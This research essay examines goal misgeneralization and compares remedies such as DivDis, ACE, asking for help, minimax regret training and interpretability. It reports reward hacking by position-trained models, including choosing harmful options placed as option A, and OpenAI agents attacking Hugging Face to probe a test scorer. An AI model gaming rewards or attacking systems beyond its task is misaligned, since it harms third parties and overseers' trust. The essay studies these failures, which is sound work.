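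Before fine-tuning a model, Zhang and colleagues recorded its internal activity as it read each question, then used this to predict how harmful its answers would be after fine-tuning. The predictions were useful and required no assumption about the model's goals, but they explained only 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness among questions.

### Always option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) report an experiment with unambiguously correct feedback in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on school mathematics problems converted to multiple-choice questions. In training, the models earned reward for choosing the right answer, which was always option A. In the test, the right answer could be any of the four options.

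Qwen2.5-1.5B chose option A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right. After the same training with shuffled options, it got about 67% right. The larger Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Two of the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, so correct but ambiguous rewards did not have the same effect on every model.

Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. In Qwen2.5-3B, a judging model found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice on 66% of questions, while a cruder check of only the last number in the reasoning found this on 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but both figures were far higher than after training with shuffled options, when they were 6% and zero. The model had therefore kept much of its mathematical ability, so a loss of that ability is a poor explanation of its low score.

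This is close to a clear case of goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition. The feedback was correct, the model kept its ability, and its behaviour fitted another task almost perfectly. But the other task should be non-trivial, and few tasks are more trivial than always choosing A.

Calling the rule "choose A" a goal also adds nothing, just as "seeks snow" added nothing to "uses snow as a feature". Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B, which both descriptions predict. The difference between a habit of choosing A and the goal of having its answer marked correct would show if the model could rearrange the options before answering. A model with that goal might move the right answer to A, but the habit alone would not lead a model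 to do so.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced an even sharper split between ability and behaviour. They gave a model identical questions under two labels and rewarded correct answers under only one of them. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under that label and fell from 40% to zero under the other, where the model refused to answer. But they had first taught the model two patterns of behaviour, each of which included refusing under one label. The result shows that correct rewards can select a bad pattern the model has already learned, but it is little evidence of how often such patterns arise without being taught.

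### The motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, not stealing answer keys. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, based this on the agents' messages to one another and on about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning.

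Attributing a goal to the agent is useful here because it helps predict when the agent will stop. An agent that wants answer keys should stop once it has them, whereas one that wants to understand the scorer should keep looking. But METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Training may have rewarded similar conduct, in which case the feedback was wrong and the goal, even if real, was not misgeneralized. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of a motive, since some of Mishra and colleagues' models reasoned to one answer and chose another.

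### Only in video games?

Plaut wrote in 2026 that, to his knowledge, researchers had demonstrated goal misgeneralization only in video games. He thought it worth looking for in language models, where it could do substantial direct harm.

Taken literally, Plaut's statement is hard to reconcile with the definition from Shah and colleagues, who had already counted Gopher's needless questions as an example of goal misgeneralization in 2022. Gopher learned the task from ten examples in a prompt, which may be a reason to discount that case, but Mishra and colleagues got a similar result after changing their models' weights with thousands of correct rewards. Their paper appeared in August 2026, so Plaut may not have seen it.

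His statement holds up better if a demonstration has to show that the goal predicts something a simple rule doesn't. The rule "ask a question first" explains what Gopher did, and "choose A" explains what the mathematics models did. The mouse that reached the corner of one maze after another is still better evidence for a misplaced goal than either of them. To match it, an experimenter would have to train a language model with correct feedback, block its usual way of reaching the suspected goal, and see whether it found another way.

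## Choosing research and remedies

An engineer whose agent keeps running past coins may care more about fixing the failure than naming it. If "it learned the wrong goal" and "it made an out-of-distribution error" lead her to the same fixes, it hardly matters which description she uses. One way to check is to ask, for each remedy researchers have tried, whether they could have proposed and tested it without the word "goal".

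More varied training data clearly helps with both goal misgeneralization and ordinary out-of-distribution error. Moving the coin in a few training levels fixed the failure in CoinRun, and engineers fix shortcuts in image classifiers in the same way. But they have to know what to vary, and most other remedies are for cases where they don't.

### Keeping more than one answer open

When several functions fit the training data, ordinary training returns one of them without showing that the others exist. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, try to find the others and then identify which one people meant. In their example, a classifier has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, so it could be classifying either the animal or the ground. One labelled picture of a cow in a desert would show which of the two people meant.

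Their method, DivDis, trains a network with two or more final layers, called heads, each of which gives its own label. It uses labelled training images and some unlabelled images from the new conditions, and it tries to minimize

(error of the heads on the training images) + λ × (mutual information between their answers on the new images)

where λ sets how much the second part counts. Mutual information measures how well one head's answers predict the other's. It works better here than a simple count of disagreements, because a head that always gave the opposite answer on the new images would disagree every time while using exactly the same feature. After training, a person labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most, and the engineer keeps the head that got more of them right.

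Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a harder version of the Waterbirds task, in which every bird in training appeared on its matching background. DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst group. Two networks trained in the ordinary way scored 34.8% as an ensemble, and using extra labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. With four labels, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128.

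DivDis did less well on one version of the hair-colour task, where it scored 55.0% on the worst group. Just Train Twice, which trains a classifier and then retrains it with extra weight on the examples it got wrong, scored 81.1% when tuned on the worst group's accuracy but 40.6% when tuned only on average accuracy. DivDis scored 55.0% in both cases. DivDis also can't help if the unlabelled images contain no desert cows, because the heads then have no informative examples to disagree on.

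None of this requires the idea of a goal, but the case is less simple for a similar method that Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied to the game CoinRun. They first trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward, and an algorithm called ACE compared the new screens with rewarded and unrewarded screens from training. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical picture for each. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on levels with the coin moved, using the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version used no human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates.

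| Agent | Share of levels on which it got a moved coin |
| --- | --- |
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The agent with ordinary training was hardly better at getting coins than one that ignored the screen. The agent trained with ACE sometimes went back for a coin it had passed, which is good evidence that it was pursuing the coin. It still failed on more than a quarter of the levels. Without a comparison with an agent trained on moved coins with the real reward, it is unclear how much room for improvement was left. Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that he had seen good progress with half as many examples. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it works.

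The person in this experiment told the agent what to aim for on every level by choosing once between two reward functions. Correcting a move would have taught it only what to do on one screen. Thinking about the ambiguity in terms of goals therefore helps in deciding what to ask. A sceptic can accept this and still say that these are goals the designers might have had. The method works whether or not the original agent had a goal.

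### Asking for help

The distribution-shift description suggests a different remedy, having the agent detect unfamiliar situations and ask someone what to do. Established detectors were poor at detecting moved coins, but there are mathematical results on what asking for help can achieve when detection works.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that faces a series of situations. In each one it can act or ask what a mentor would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding one is the product of its chances at each step, so small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

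They define the agent's regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. Their first result is that achieving both is impossible in general. Suppose the possible situations fall into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section is useless in the next. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and it can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even if its mentor never would.

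The guarantee therefore needs some assumptions:

- A mentor is always available. The agent only has to do nearly as well as the mentor, so the guarantee is worth little if the mentor is careless.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.
- Advice carries over to similar situations. If x and x′ are two situations, following the mentor's advice for x′ in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × (distance between x and x′), for some fixed number L.

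The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives each a weight. On randomly chosen steps, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of the candidates that would have acted differently. On other steps, it picks a candidate, with a probability that depends on the weights, and searches for a similar past situation in which the mentor recommended the action the candidate proposes. If none is close enough, it queries the mentor. The random queries make mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each mistake.

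If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on regret shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the limit on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). Both limits approach zero slowly. Halving the limit on regret takes about eight times as many steps when n = 1 and about two million times as many when n = 10. These are worst-case limits, so an agent may do much better in practice.

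This result covers only avoiding catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove under similar assumptions that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward per step as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even though some errors may be permanent and nobody resets it after a mistake. They compare the agent with a mentor who started in the same place. Otherwise, an agent that had trapped itself somewhere with no reward would look fine, because all its remaining actions would be equally bad.

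For goal misgeneralization, the doubtful assumption is that advice carries over to similar situations. Moving a coin changes few pixels but can reverse the correct action. If the agent measures distance in pixels, L has to be very large, and the guarantee is almost meaningless until T is enormous. If it measures distance by the coin's position, L can be modest, but training with every coin at the wall doesn't teach an agent to measure distance that way. Plaut and his co-authors suggest that an out-of-distribution detector could supply the distances, but it would have to react to the coin.

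Neither proof refers to the agent's goal, and the mentor only recommends actions, so this programme could easily exist without the goal description. A suspected goal might still help an engineer decide when the agent should ask the mentor. An engineer who thinks the agent is heading for the wall would want it to ask when it passes a coin instead of after it reaches the wall.

### Choosing training levels by regret

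Minimax regret training is the best candidate for a remedy that comes from the goal description. If the cheese is worth 1 point and lies away from the corner in one of every 1,000 training levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses only 0.001 points on average, and ordinary training may never correct it. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret (the gap between the best possible score and the mouse's), so it would choose only levels with the cheese away from the corner. The mouse would then lose 1 point every time until it learned to go to the cheese.

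*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that this works in the ideal case. The policy sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret. If training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε, that policy falls at most ε short of optimal on any level, and therefore at most ε short on average in deployment, however common the awkward levels are. The proof covers only levels the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes the reward is correct on them.

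Real adversaries are much weaker. One of the two tested samples levels from the ordinary training distribution and keeps those on which the agent's regret seems highest. The other also makes small edits to the levels it keeps. In the game with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels put the cheese somewhere else, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When the adversary that edits levels was given the best possible score for each one, it did very well in all three games even if only one level in 100,000 separated the proxy from the intended goal. With no such levels, it could succeed only if its edits could create some.

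Knowing the best possible score requires a program that can solve each level, and nobody has one for most real tasks. The more realistic versions estimated it with the highest score the agent had ever achieved on the level. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom got a high score by luck when chests were scarce, so this estimate was too low on exactly the levels that mattered. With these estimates, training with the adversary that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

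Researchers were already promoting regret-based training as a way to speed up agents' learning and make their skills more robust before they used it to fix goals. It also doesn't require identifying the proxy. Just Train Twice does something similar for classifiers, which have no meaningful goal.

Describing the error in terms of goals helped more with the test than with the method. To test whether regret-based training helps, the researchers used two reward functions to sort levels by whether the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. A level fails to separate the goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. This is more exact than checking whether the cheese is in the corner, because a mouse may have to pass through the cheese on its way to the corner even if the cheese is elsewhere. Thinking about two goals makes it much easier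 to see which levels separate them, though a sceptic could work out the same list from the rule "go to the corner".

Like *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that may improve both skills and goals. Its agents propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. The paper argues that better estimates reduce both capability failures and goal misgeneralization, because an agent must understand its own abilities to judge targets well and reject bad ones. The work did not start from the distinction between goals and capabilities, and the paper discusses it only afterwards. Its "goals" are also targets that the agent sets explicitly, so they are easier to inspect than whatever the CoinRun agent learned.

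### Having a language model review the agent

If the difficulty is knowing what to vary, a language model might be able to help. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a mouse agent in mazes where the cheese always lay within a region at the top right. They paused training two thirds of the way through and recorded 300 runs. They gave GPT-4 Turbo samples of these runs and a description of the mazes, and asked how the training might lead the agent to generalize its goal badly. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo pointed out that nothing in training separated the cheese from its location.

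GPT-4 suggested moving the cheese, so the researchers recorded 158 runs in mazes where it could be anywhere. They then had GPT-4 choose between the runs in each of 1,800 pairs. It tended to favour whichever run came second, so they presented every pair in both orders. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to reward the mouse for the rest of its training, in the original mazes.

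They tried ten sizes of region. With seven of them, the mouse did better than one trained only on the ordinary reward when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. With the other three, it did about as well. There was no improvement when the region was a single square. That makes sense, because the cheese never left the corner in the original mazes, so the reward model would have had no cases of ignored cheese to penalize.

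It would have been simpler to continue training with the cheese moved, as GPT-4 suggested, but Nait El Barj and Sautory have in mind cases where designers can't change the training environment or can't get rewards in a new one. GPT-4 helped without being able to solve the mazes itself, which is encouraging for using language models as supervisors. But the maze experiment that Nait El Barj and Sautory copied dates from 2022, and GPT-4 may have read about it, so the 80% figure could be too optimistic for an unfamiliar task.

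The prompt given to GPT-4 was worded in terms of goals, but the useful part of the reply was that two things always occurred together. Asking "Which features never vary separately in training?" might have produced the same reply. Nobody seems to have compared the two prompts. The comparison would take little work, and it would be a rare chance to measure directly whether the goal description helps anyone find a flaw.

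### Reading the policy

An engineer could also look for the wrong goal in the policy itself. This is easiest if the policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trains such trees directly by reinforcement learning, so a person can read the actual policy rather than an approximation of a neural network. The thesis includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization in a small grid game called DistShift, along with trees that Marton retrained on randomly varied versions of the game.

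If an engineer reads a decision tree that checks for a wall ahead but never checks where the target is, she can tell without testing that the agent won't respond if the target moves. But she has found a rule, and once she can read the whole rule, "it wants to reach the corner" tells her nothing more about what the agent will do. If the tree only encodes a fixed route, the failure may even be one of capability. Marton also acknowledges that tree-based models struggle with images, so reading the tree wouldn't be much use for an agent that plays CoinRun from pixels.

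Neural networks are much harder to read, but Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the maze-solving mouse's network that track the cheese, and they steered the mouse by editing them. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, edited the network to send the mouse to each square in turn, and averaged the probabilities of the moves along the direct path. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If each move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would follow the whole path only about 3% of the time, although it might still arrive by a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit.

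The edited mouse also sometimes ignored its new target, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. So the edit changes where the network locates the cheese, but it doesn't repair the original fault, because the mouse is no more reliable at going there.

Reading a goal from a model's internal activity also depends on timing. In the grid experiments from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity contained more information about the layout and later moves before the model reasoned about its next move than afterwards, when the activity was more narrowly about the next move. A monitor that checked only after the reasoning could miss part of the plan.

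Rajcic and Søgaard have a more basic objection to classifiers that look for goals inside a system, which is that someone has to train them on examples of systems that have goals and hope the classifiers generalize. Similar goals also remain hard to tell apart. Such a classifier could itself learn a shortcut, so anyone who relies on one should test it under a distribution shift too.

Of all these programmes, the search for goals inside networks depends most on the goal description. Someone looking for a destination inside the network is much more likely to expect that changing one number will redirect a whole sequence of moves than a sceptic who calls the cheese-tracking channels features, although that label is accurate too. So far, researchers have learned a fair amount about the network that controls one simulated mouse, but the work hasn't produced a repair that engineers can depend on.

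### Which description to use

Diagnosing a failure should start with the distribution shift. The first step is to list what differed between training and use, then check whether the feedback was correct and whether the intended behaviour would have scored equally well in training. These checks assume very little about the system and often find the fault. Only after them is it worth asking whether the system stayed competent, and at what. If it kept reaching the same outcome by different means, that outcome can be named as a suspected goal. Classifiers seldom do this, so it is usually enough to name the feature the classifier relied on.

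*When predicting what the system will do next,* it makes sense to rely on its apparent goal if that goal has already predicted behavior better than a simple rule on a test where the two disagreed. It helps to write down both predictions before the next test. If the rule is short and complete, as it may be for a small decision tree, the rule is the better choice. For an agent nobody has trained yet, the planned sequence of training objects may give a rough idea of its preferences. Predictions about kinds of change that nobody has tested deserve much less confidence.

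How an engineer should repair the system depends on what she has available. If she can simulate the awkward situations and trusts the reward in them, she can train on them, using regret to search for them if they are rare. If she has only unlabelled examples, she can train several hypotheses and ask a person which is right. If she has neither, the agent will need someone to ask. She can choose among these methods without deciding whether the agent has a goal. The idea of a goal becomes useful again when she checks the repair, because a higher score may only mean that the agent has become better at avoiding monsters. She should test the agent where the suspected goal and the intended one call for different behaviour. If the agent has several ways to reach the suspected goal, she should also block the usual one and see whether it finds another.
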